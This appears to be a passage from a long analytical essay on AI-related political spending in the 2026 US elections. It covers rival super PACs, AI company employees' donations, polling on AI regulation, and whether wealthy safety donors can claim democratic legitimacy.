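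The advertisements may also have been bad. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to donors on a forum for effective altruists, mocked Leading the Future for accusing Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, of secretly working for the AI industry. It also described leaflets that used online jargon such as "doomer" on people who had never heard the word. The appeal sought money for Bores, so it is not neutral, but a more skilful campaign might well have hurt him more.

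If the attacks helped Bores, there was less reason to spend $19 million offsetting them. Shortly before the vote, Jobs and Democracy told The New Republic that the contest had narrowed to the RAISE Act's author and a co-sponsor, which was "proof that Leading the Future's plan has backfired". Jobs and Democracy had already bought most of its advertising by then. Safety donors can answer that the early and later attacks had different effects. Think Big had spent an estimated $2.4 million by mid-May and spent more than twice that amount between then and the vote. A heavy final attack with no reply might have undone what Bores had gained from the publicity.

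The polling stopped too early to test that answer. The last independent public poll, by Emerson College on 21 May, had Bores and Lasher about level, and AI groups spent almost two-thirds of their money after 4 June. Bores's four-point loss could mean that the attacks hurt him badly and his allies offset most of the damage, or that neither campaign moved many votes.

The March poll gives a rough comparison, though it came from a group on Bores's side and a one-point lead means little. Between then and primary day, AI groups spent about $25 million more on the race, most of it for Bores. He gained about 15 points, while Lasher, whom they neither attacked nor supported, gained about 20. Both probably benefited as undecided voters made up their minds, and Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement.

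The district was also unusual, so the result is weak evidence about other districts. A super PAC funded by Trump donors was likely to provoke a backlash among Manhattan Democrats. Voters in a swing district might have reacted differently or ignored who the donors were. Bores's past work at Palantir may also have lost him votes that another supporter of AI regulation would have kept.

### What voters were choosing between

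The two leading candidates had similar positions on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. A week before the vote, Carson called him "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." After winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

Safety donors and voters who thought AI was the most important issue still had good reason to prefer Bores to Lasher. Bores had led the fight for the RAISE Act and could explain the technology from experience, and a member of Congress who specializes in a subject can do more than one who simply votes the right way. But that is a narrow difference for AI groups to spend $27 million on. Leading the Future gained even less in policy, since defeating Bores sent another supporter of his law to Congress.

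The spending also helped shape what the candidates talked about. Bores's campaign said it had never planned to centre the race on AI safety, and that the feuding super PACs had made it his defining issue. Residents who spoke informally with reporters from The New Yorker were just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party, according to Nguyen. The candidates spent part of the June debate arguing about which billionaires were backing whom.

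It is unclear how much the AI money displaced discussion of other subjects. Some advertisements for Bores presented him as a champion of the working class and may have told voters something about wages or rents. Schlossberg was already famous, and George Conway, a former Republican, built his campaign around removing Trump from office, so neither depended on AI groups for attention. But a candidate with an equally detailed housing plan could not have expected $19 million from people who cared about housing. AI got that much attention because people with AI fortunes were on both sides of the argument.

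## Donations from AI company employees

Alex Bores's biggest supporters gave through super PACs, but his campaign also received hundreds of thousands of dollars directly from people who work at AI companies. Safety donors can cite these gifts when critics call their side plutocratic. Four people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money, while engineers and researchers at several companies chose to donate in support of stricter rules. These employees could be a broader democratic base than a few billionaires, but that depends on how many gave, how rich they are and whether they acted independently.

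### How many people gave

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. The Anthropic donors had given an average of more than $12,500 each, so the 302 donations came from about 70 people.

The median gift was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. Donors had given an average of about $12,500, equal to 500 donations of $25. One candidate may accept only $7,000 from one person, so giving that much requires supporting more than one candidate. The three largest donors at Anthropic had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 across several campaigns.

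By mid-October the recorded total had reached $5.29 million, according to *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's campaign finance tracker. The tracker covers only selected AI-related committees and candidates, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one from March. About $4.15 million of the October total, or 78%, went to super PACs and came from seven people, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

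Candidates received about $780,000. Three Democrats got 84% of that: Bores ($263,000); Scott Wiener ($202,000), who led the work on California's SB 53; and Manny Rutinel ($192,000), a Colorado state legislator.

Giving was just as concentrated at Google DeepMind. Its staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and $250,000 of that came from one engineer.

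Anthropic employees also gave at the state level, where contribution limits can be much higher. Paviour reports in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra* that a dozen of them gave Becerra about $470,000 late in California's primary for governor. They gave an average of about $39,000 each, which is more than most small donors will give to politics in their lifetimes.

A wider range of Anthropic's staff, including recruiters and sales managers, gave to AnthroPAC, which the company set up in April. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) shows that the PAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October.

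AnthroPAC's donations resemble those of other corporate PACs. It gave a few thousand dollars each to leaders of both parties, including Chuck Schumer and Tom Emmer, and $15,000 to each party's House and Senate campaign committees. It also gave $3,500 to Jay Obernolte, whose draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The money may help Anthropic get meetings with powerful members of Congress, but it doesn't consistently support candidates who want strict rules.

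### Why candidates prefer hard money

A campaign can spend hard money on whatever it needs most, such as staff, rallies or advertisements. A super PAC is not allowed to coordinate its spending with the candidate, so it has to guess what would help, and some of its money goes to its own staff. Federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election, so a campaign can buy more airtime with the same money.

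Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and outside help second. If a super PAC runs a foolish advertisement, the candidate cannot stop it but may suffer for it.

The legal limit also favors groups with many members who can each spare thousands of dollars. Greg Brockman can give a candidate $7,000, the same as any engineer at his company, so a candidate who wants a lot of hard money needs many donors.

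In October 2025, Scott Alexander described on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, who these donors might be. His model was AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group whose supporters he called "moderately numerous, moderately well-off, and very committed". Billionaires are too few to raise much hard money. There may be many people who give $25, but it takes 280 of them to match one donor who gives the $7,000 maximum, and they are hard to organise for an obscure congressional race. Alexander thought effective altruists could fill the same role as AIPAC's donors. If 1,000 of them gave the maximum, they would raise $7 million.

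This explains well why the method works, but it does not make the donors more representative. Alexander acknowledged that the "committed group of ordinary people" he had in mind might not include waiters and bartenders. The limit still reduces inequality. The maximum donation is 280 times as large as a $25 donation, while Brockman's $12.5 million gift to Leading the Future was 500,000 times as large.

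Hard money probably mattered less in the Manhattan race than its advantages suggest. Super PACs spent about $19 million supporting Bores, more than 70 times what Anthropic staff gave his campaign, so each dollar from staff would have had to be more than 70 times as effective as a super PAC dollar to matter as much. The same donations could have much more influence in a race with little outside spending.

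### How the donors were recruited

Alexander also used his post to ask readers for money. He published it on the day Bores entered the race and said that donations made that day would be "especially impactful". He warned that giving to Democrats might make it harder for donors to work in a Republican administration, and promised to tell readers if Wiener ran for Congress.

Transformer found several public threads urging readers to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener, the two who had received the most from Anthropic staff by March. The longer appeals treated a donation as an investment and estimated how much money would raise a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point. Some included a special donation link so the campaign could tell which money came from people worried about AI.

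Every political movement recruits donors, and these appeals are not improper, but they make the donors less independent of one another. Eighty Anthropic donations to Bores are not 80 separate judgments about who should represent Manhattan if many of the donors read the same arguments and work in the same offices. The links also showed the campaign that it would lose a whole group of donors if Bores changed his mind about AI.

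Some safety donors worked outside the AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give. He gave to both parties. He did not want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry had done in 2024, when, in his view, its money shaped most candidates' positions. He also worried that politicians might stay quiet for fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Other donors gave Curi similar reasons.

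Their explanation fits the idea of a counterweight better than a wish to elect one particular candidate would. But it depends on Leading the Future remaining a threat, and by October the network had spent less than its opponents expected. Curi reported that safety advocates saw this as an opportunity, but donors who give more because the other side is spending less than expected are no longer acting as a counterweight.

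### OpenAI's staff and the second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but they did not make the second gift. Around 11 June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times made the message public at the end of September, as Stan recounts.

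Many employees had objected to the first gift, which they saw as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a meeting in May, they questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the network, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the statement distancing OpenAI from outside political groups, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

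Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Stan. Lehane, who had advised on setting up the network, told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", according to Transformer.

It is hard to say how much the employees influenced Brockman's decision. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that some of them support, said pressure from inside and outside the company had changed his mind, and Curi also attributes the decision partly to the internal revolt. But the second gift was already late at the end of March, before the May meeting. News of the employees' donations to Guardrails came in July, a month after Brockman's message, so it could not have influenced him. Staff pressure probably contributed, along with bad publicity and his own doubts.

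If pressure from colleagues did stop the gift, it had a larger effect than their donations, because the missing $25 million is almost five times the total the tracker recorded from Anthropic's staff by October. The pressure would also have reduced the amount of money in the election, while a matching gift from a safety donor would have increased it. People who believe in political equality should prefer less money in the election, because it leaves wealthy donors with less influence over voters.

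The employees had this influence because AI companies compete fiercely for the best researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. Galbraith's steelworkers had to organise because each of them was weak alone. A leading AI researcher, by contrast, can threaten to leave and have another offer within days, though the employees' influence will last only as long as the companies need them.

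Others may see the researchers as another small group with too much power. One source close to the Trump administration complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The researchers' power over their employer also has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken its trust. Curi took the firings as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate.

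### Guardrails Alliance

Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that they had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. The group's institutional funders include the Working Families Party as well as the teachers' and professors' organisations, as Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect*.

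The group never expected to match Leading the Future's spending. Adam Green, a founding board member of its sister nonprofit, Guardrails Action, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the industry's advertising "from an asset to a liability" by telling voters who its funders were. Green thought Anthropic was badly placed to deliver that message because it "doesn't have clean hands".

Seven OpenAI employees had given Guardrails more than $215,000 by mid-July, according to Fearn. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. He had also given $200,000 to DREAM NYC, the super PAC supporting Bores. His donations totaled at least $428,000. He told WIRED he had become worried that four years of research on AI's harms would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

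Thomas had said the group did not want to fight the industry with "another set of billionaires", and none of its publicly named donors is known to be one. But Cerón Uribe's gift of $200,000, which very few teachers could afford, was equal to more than a quarter of the $741,778 that the super PAC reported raising by the end of June.

By October, Guardrails' super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million, according to Curi. Like Public First Action, the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Guardrails could support its claim about billionaires by publicly naming the nonprofit's large donors.

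Its choice of targets has also angered some Democrats. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates backed by Leading the Future (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Democratic congressman from California, Jimmy Gomez. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez, saying he had been fighting for AI safeguards.

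Critics in the party warned that attacking Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. That could happen in a close contest between the parties, but it was not a danger in Gomez's race. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election whatever their party, and Gomez's opponent was Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist.

A better objection is that Leading the Future's support reveals little about a politician's views on AI. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) announced a letter from 14 groups asking Gomez and four other Democrats to reject the network's endorsement. The other four included Josh Gottheimer, whom Public First Action praised in an advertisement, and Sam Liccardo, who received $2,000 from AnthroPAC. Both sides were therefore supporting some of the same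 politicians. Politicians cannot stop a super PAC from supporting them, though any of the five could have publicly disowned the support.

Guardrails also hoped to influence politicians it did not attack. Thomas told Curi the midterms would test whether candidates who took AI industry money lost, and whether people clearly understood the money as a central reason. Leading the Future wanted politicians to draw the opposite lesson from its campaign against Bores. Both groups were trying to make examples of a few politicians, though Guardrails had far less to spend and wanted to punish candidates for accepting the industry's help rather than for writing a law.

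Leading the Future replied that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The network had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans by then. But it had also spent $8 million trying to keep a leading supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, which weakens its argument.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with the boss

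*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes Anthropic's staff and executives as walking "in lockstep". At OpenAI, the biggest staff donors other than Brockman, the company's president, opposed him. The OpenAI donations are better evidence of independence, because these donors took some risk by opposing a powerful colleague and had no obvious way to gain from it at work.

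The pattern of donations at Anthropic is harder to interpret. Employees may have given because they felt their leaders expected it, or because people who fear an AI catastrophe choose to work at a company that talks about one. Jan Leike's case supports the second explanation. He left OpenAI over its approach to safety before joining Anthropic, and has given $600,000 to the Public First network's super PACs. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens.

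Some of them have also criticised Anthropic. Curi notes that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. Employees willing to do that are unlikely to donate merely to please their chief executive. A clearer test would be whether staff support a candidate or a rule that the company opposes.

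OpenAI's employee donors overwhelmingly favoured the safety side, but 99% of their money went to the industry side. In June, Transformer's *OpenAI* listed $12.6 million in donations from the company's employees. Brockman had given $12.5 million of that to Leading the Future, and nobody else on the list had given to the network. About ten colleagues had given roughly $103,000 to Bores and Wiener.

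These donors were still a small minority of a company that employs thousands. Employees who gave nothing may have agreed with Brockman, disliked political donations, or been unable to give because they were foreign citizens without permanent residence. The filings show that some employees disagreed with their president, but not what most employees thought.

### A broader base of the well-off

Employee donations do better on some of the five tests than the safety donors' other money. Direct gifts to candidates are the most transparent money in the contest, although the filings can contain mistakes. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from an employee who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Voters could still learn far more from these filings than from the accounts of Public First Action.

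OpenAI's dissenters also have a good claim to be checking an existing power, because they work under the president whose spending they opposed. Anthropic's staff work for a competitor and are not subject to his power in the same way, so their claim is weaker under Galbraith's theory, even if their fears are sincere.

OpenAI and Anthropic staff also differ in what they might gain personally from regulation, though both often hold shares in their employer. Strict rules could reduce the value of an OpenAI researcher's shares, so financial interest does not easily explain donations that support such rules. Anthropic's staff, like the company itself, are accused of regulatory capture, although the laws they support also bind Anthropic.

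A candidate who angers an employee who gave $7,000 loses only that amount, while a single super PAC donor can withdraw millions. This protects candidates from pressure by any one employee, but the public has no control over the employees as a group. The filings also do not show whether the public shares the donors' aims, because people who can spare thousands of dollars for politics are not a representative sample.

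The employees fall well short of Andrias and Sachs's standard, which is mass membership among people without wealth. Seventy people gave an average of $12,500, and even 700 such donors would not meet the standard. The petition "pacing the frontier" came closer in one respect. More than 1,000 staff at AI companies backed it, according to Curi, and every signature counted equally, regardless of the signer's seniority or wealth.

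The teachers' and professors' organisations behind Guardrails come closer still to representing ordinary people, because they collect dues from members on ordinary salaries and answer to them. But those members do not directly choose which candidates Guardrails attacks, and the published total of $11.7 million does not separate the organisations' money from wealthy individuals' money. Guardrails would have a much stronger claim to represent ordinary people if most of the total came from dues than if most came from a few engineers.

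## The November 2026 results and what the public wants

Most donors to the safety campaign are much richer than the voters they hoped to reach, but they can argue that those voters agree with them. This is probably their strongest claim to legitimacy, because a donor who spends money to get what most people want is harder to call a plutocrat than one who spends it to prevent what they want. Polls are one test of whether voters agree, and the election of 3 November 2026 is a rougher one.

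### Polls on AI rules

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults what the government should prioritise. In response, 80% wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, set up to help the United States compete in technologies such as AI. This sponsor had no obvious reason to want a result that favoured caution.

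The nonpartisan Pew Research Center found a similar balance in an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025. Of those surveyed, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Pollsters in the election year mostly asked about AI's dangers rather than rules for it. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought this almost certain. In another survey, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth when they warned of dangers.

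These numbers are bad for anyone who opposes all AI rules, but Leading the Future accepts some, so it too could claim to agree with Gallup's 80%. Neither the Gallup question nor the Pew question covered strictness or preemption, which the two networks disagree about.

The 80% figure also depends on Gallup's wording. Gallup mentioned one drawback of keeping the rules, slower development, and combined AI safety with the security of personal data, which almost everyone wants. The figure would probably have been smaller if Gallup had added that slower development might let China take the lead. With a question only about preventing a catastrophe, it could have been higher or lower.

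### A low priority for most voters

People can hold an opinion about AI without basing their vote on it. According to Rogelberg, David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

Two October polls produced even smaller numbers because respondents had to pick a single issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll chose AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. That put AI joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country, which still placed it above education. AI also ranked above crime and gun policy in a Times/Siena poll of battleground states.

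Campaigns acted as if AI mattered more than this. The House Democrats' campaign committee uses public web pages to tell friendly super PACs which messages it wants them to use. In almost half of the key battleground races, those pages mentioned AI or data centres, often to attack Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

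Brad Carson of Public First argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. He may be right about how candidates win, but a small group of intense voters is a different source of legitimacy from a large majority. Most of the 80% in Gallup's poll had other issues in mind when they voted, so safety donors cannot claim that a large majority is intensely committed to their cause.

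### What voters think of AI money

A majority might want AI rules and still dislike the people paying to promote them. Gallagher (2026) writes in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* that polls now show American voters ranking money in politics as the top problem, and that even Democratic voters do not trust the party to deal with it. The article is an opinion piece and does not identify the polls. Other surveys from the same months put the economy first, so the ranking probably depends on how the question is worded.

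We cannot tell from voters' general hostility to money in politics whether they distinguish donors who want AI rules from donors who oppose them. A pollster could test this by telling one group of respondents that AI investors had paid for a candidate's advertisements, and another that employees of an AI company had paid for them because they wanted stricter rules. A third group would hear nothing about the donors. If support for the candidate were lower in the first two groups than in the third, and by the same amount, the safety donors' good intentions would matter little to voters.

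Micah Lasher rebuked both AI companies in his victory speech, which suggests he expected his supporters to resent them. Guardrails Alliance drew a similar conclusion when it presented itself as a group of workers and activists and kept its distance from Anthropic.

### Where the $79 million went

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. About a third of it, $27 million, went to the Manhattan primary. White classified $50.2 million of the total as help for Democrats and $28.8 million as help for Republicans. This split exaggerates the tilt toward Democrats, because money spent against one Democrat in a primary seems to count as help for the other Democrats. That would include the attacks on Alex Bores. Without the Manhattan primary, Democrats received about $23 million, less than Republicans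 did.

The safety side had spent $48 million by mid-October, including donations by individuals as well as groups, according to an analysis shared with Curi. In the same week, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million. The comparison is rough because the second figure leaves out other industry donors and covers fewer kinds of giving. Even so, a gap of nearly $20 million makes it hard to describe the safety donors as the weaker side by then.

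Leading the Future also reported no donations from July to September. Ron Conway, an investor and large Democratic donor, regretted giving to the network, according to his adviser Jay Carney. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports.

The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It supported the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, so its support for him can hardly have been a reward for opposing regulation. According to Sledge, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, when fewer voters were paying attention.

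South Carolina was the exception. The network's super PACs supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, and one of the contributors was Building the Future, a new super PAC in favour of data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and said Graham cared more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. Andrews won. Published figures for the AI money behind Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

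White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the results race by race. These are the main ones in which AI groups had spent money:

| Race | AI group | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | At least $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First network | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
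| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First network | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First network | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
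| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

Guardrails had also targeted three other candidates supported by Leading the Future, in Montana, Arizona and California. Those races were still too close to call the morning after the election.

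### Two readings of the results

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's super PACs had fallen flat while "safety PACs won big". The Public First network called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Fortune looked at the closest races and found that most of the Republicans supported by either network had lost, according to Stan.

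Both readings fit the results, because the candidate's party mattered much more than the donor. The safety donors did well in Colorado, where they opposed a Republican, and badly in Alabama, where they had supported one. Hashim was also wrong to call South Carolina the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered. The group had spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint, whose race in Montana was too close to call.

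Easy races inflate both networks' win rates, as they did Fairshake's. After the Manhattan primary, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won, and so had every Public First candidate except Bores. But Leading the Future's Democratic arm, for example, had spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that he already led by 15 to 20 points. Suppose a group gives $50,000 to each of 38 candidates who are certain to win and $5 million to each of two candidates in close races, both of whom lose. The group can advertise a 95% win rate, although 84% of its money went to losing candidates.

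White measured the same thing for AI and crypto super PACs together. Safe races made up 61% of the races they spent on but only 18% of their spending. In the 12 competitive races decided by 4 November, they spent $74.7 million supporting the losing side and $28.3 million supporting the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, especially Fairshake's spending in Ohio.

The Democratic victory also makes it hard to tell what effect, if any, the AI money had. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House, by some measures its best result since Watergate. Republicans lost in Kansas and Texas, where AI super PACs had spent little or nothing. Other kinds of money failed too. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $446 million and that his candidates won only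 one of the 21 races he entered outside Texas. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) notes that two billionaires who ran for office themselves, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, also lost.

In Colorado, Evans had won his seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a small national swing against Republicans would probably have removed him without the safety donors' $600,000. To claim credit, the donors would have to show that he lost more ground than similar Republicans they did not target. If those Republicans lost eight points and Evans lost ten, the money might explain the two-point difference. The same comparison would show how much AI contributed to Graham's defeat.

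Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked for an effect of candidates' views instead. It had scored every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at that point were boosters. That count means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. On data centres, the average Republican leaned towards the boosters and the average Democrat towards the sceptics, so many boosters will lose whenever Republicans lose heavily. Newsweek also described two of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, although two of five is 40%.

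### The vote against data centres

The results were much clearer when people voted directly on a policy. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, according to Stan. This was consistent with a Gallup poll in May, in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

This was a defeat for the AI industry, but not quite a victory for the safety donors. Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone can object to all three without having a view on whether independent experts should test new models before release. The safety donors had not made restricting data centres their main cause, and the most popular restriction on AI in 2026 could hurt their best-known backer, Anthropic, which needs data centres as much as OpenAI does.

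The measures are good evidence that voters distrust the industry, and politicians may now find it easier to support other kinds of AI rules. Hashim and colleagues thought AI had added to broader worries about corruption, jobs and bills. But safety donors would overstate their support if they counted every vote against a data centre as a vote for their own programme, because nobody asked those voters about it.

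### When supporters of regulation disagree

The draft bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte shows how little general support for regulation can settle. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht described the nearly 300-page draft in *The Flood* (2026). The bill would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. In return, the industry would have gained federal preemption of many state laws.

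Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, ran an advertising campaign against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and focused on preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

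Gallup's 80% figure does not show whether the public agrees with ARI or Trahan. Someone who wants AI rules could welcome the draft because it would have created national ones, or oppose it because it would have suspended rules that states had already passed. If the 80% split evenly on this, a donor who paid to defeat the draft and claimed to speak for 80% of the public would be speaking for 40%.

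There is a serious case for ARI's position. State laws were the only binding rules on advanced AI, and Congress could still have weakened the federal replacement after preemption was agreed. Carson accepts preemption in principle, so opposing this draft did not have to mean opposing every deal. Leicht adds two tactical reasons. Safety groups expected to get better terms later, as the public became more worried about AI. They had also built a broad alliance to stop an earlier ban on state AI laws, and allies such as trade unions and child safety groups would not have traded those laws for rules on catastrophic risks.

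The election made the bet on better terms look sound. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a law with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same two sponsors. That is only a forecast, and the president would still have to sign it. Meanwhile, the country has gone without the federal rules in the draft.

Leicht says he liked the draft, so he is not a neutral judge, and he concedes that it would probably have failed anyway. His main worry is that the next politician who cares about AI safety but wants to try an unusual compromise may look at what happened to Trahan and expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". Safety donors make a similar complaint about Leading the Future, which attacked Bores partly to warn others. ARI's advertisements were a much milder threat than spending $8 million to end someone's career. But they targeted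 a legislator who was trying to regulate AI, and voters who saw them learned very little about the choice she had made.

The new Congress will face many such choices. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that the winning Democrats agree on little. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligent AI. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, wants a moratorium on data centres. Other Democrats have offered many different competing bills, which Hashim and Irwin (2026) survey in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. All of these plans are consistent with the public's desire for AI rules, so a donor who supports one has to defend it on its own merits.

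### Do popular causes need rich donors?

If most people already want AI rules, why does anyone need to spend $48 million electing politicians who will pass them? Candidates want votes, so they should support a popular policy anyway. Hashim and Irwin came close to this view in October, when they wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". If they are right, Leading the Future wasted its money, and so did the donors who spent more to stop it.

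The usual reply is that large majorities often lose to small, organised groups. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. A safety rule might be worth $1 a year to each of 250 million adults and cost five companies $30 million each. Its $250 million benefit to the public would exceed its $150 million cost to the industry, so it should pass. But a dollar is too little to make a voter write to Congress, while $30 million gives each company good reason to hire lobbyists. The low ranking of AI in the polls suggests that most voters treat it as too minor to act on. Gilens and Page's disputed finding that average citizens had little independent influence on policy also supports Olson's argument.

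Recent events support each side of this argument. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, months before the Public First network existed, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before the network had spent anything. The votes against data centres also show that people can beat a rich industry on an AI question. But people who live near a proposed data centre know they may be affected, meet their neighbours and can point to a bill that may go up. People who might be harmed by a possible AI catastrophe cannot identify one another as easily, so no natural group exists to organise against it.

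Wealthy donors were involved in the earlier victories too. Coefficient Giving and others had funded AI policy groups for years. This money pays for research, lobbying and organisation, not television ads attacking or promoting anyone. Even if a diffuse majority needs help to be heard, that help does not have to be a super PAC.

Election money can also make politicians less willing to speak for the majority. Leicht reports that congressional leaders encouraged members to avoid taking a position on AI, because any race that AI money entered became a race about AI. He blames the contest between the networks, not just the industry's part in it. Safety donors wanted to free candidates from fear of one super PAC, but some candidates seem to have decided to avoid both networks.

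Rich donors were probably most needed in late 2025, when Leading the Future had just announced a $100 million fund and few voters were thinking about AI. A politician who sided with the public then could expect an expensive attack and little gratitude from voters. By October 2026, AI had become a common subject of Democratic advertising, and the industry network had stopped raising money. Safety donors could fairly say they had not known how quickly opinion would move, but once it had, they had much less reason to keep increasing their spending.

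They could also have asked more of the people who agreed with them for donations. Those people made up 80% of American adults, or about 210 million people. If one in a hundred had given $25, they would have raised about $52 million, more than the safety side had spent by mid-October.

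## Earlier wealthy counterweights: guns, climate and campaign finance

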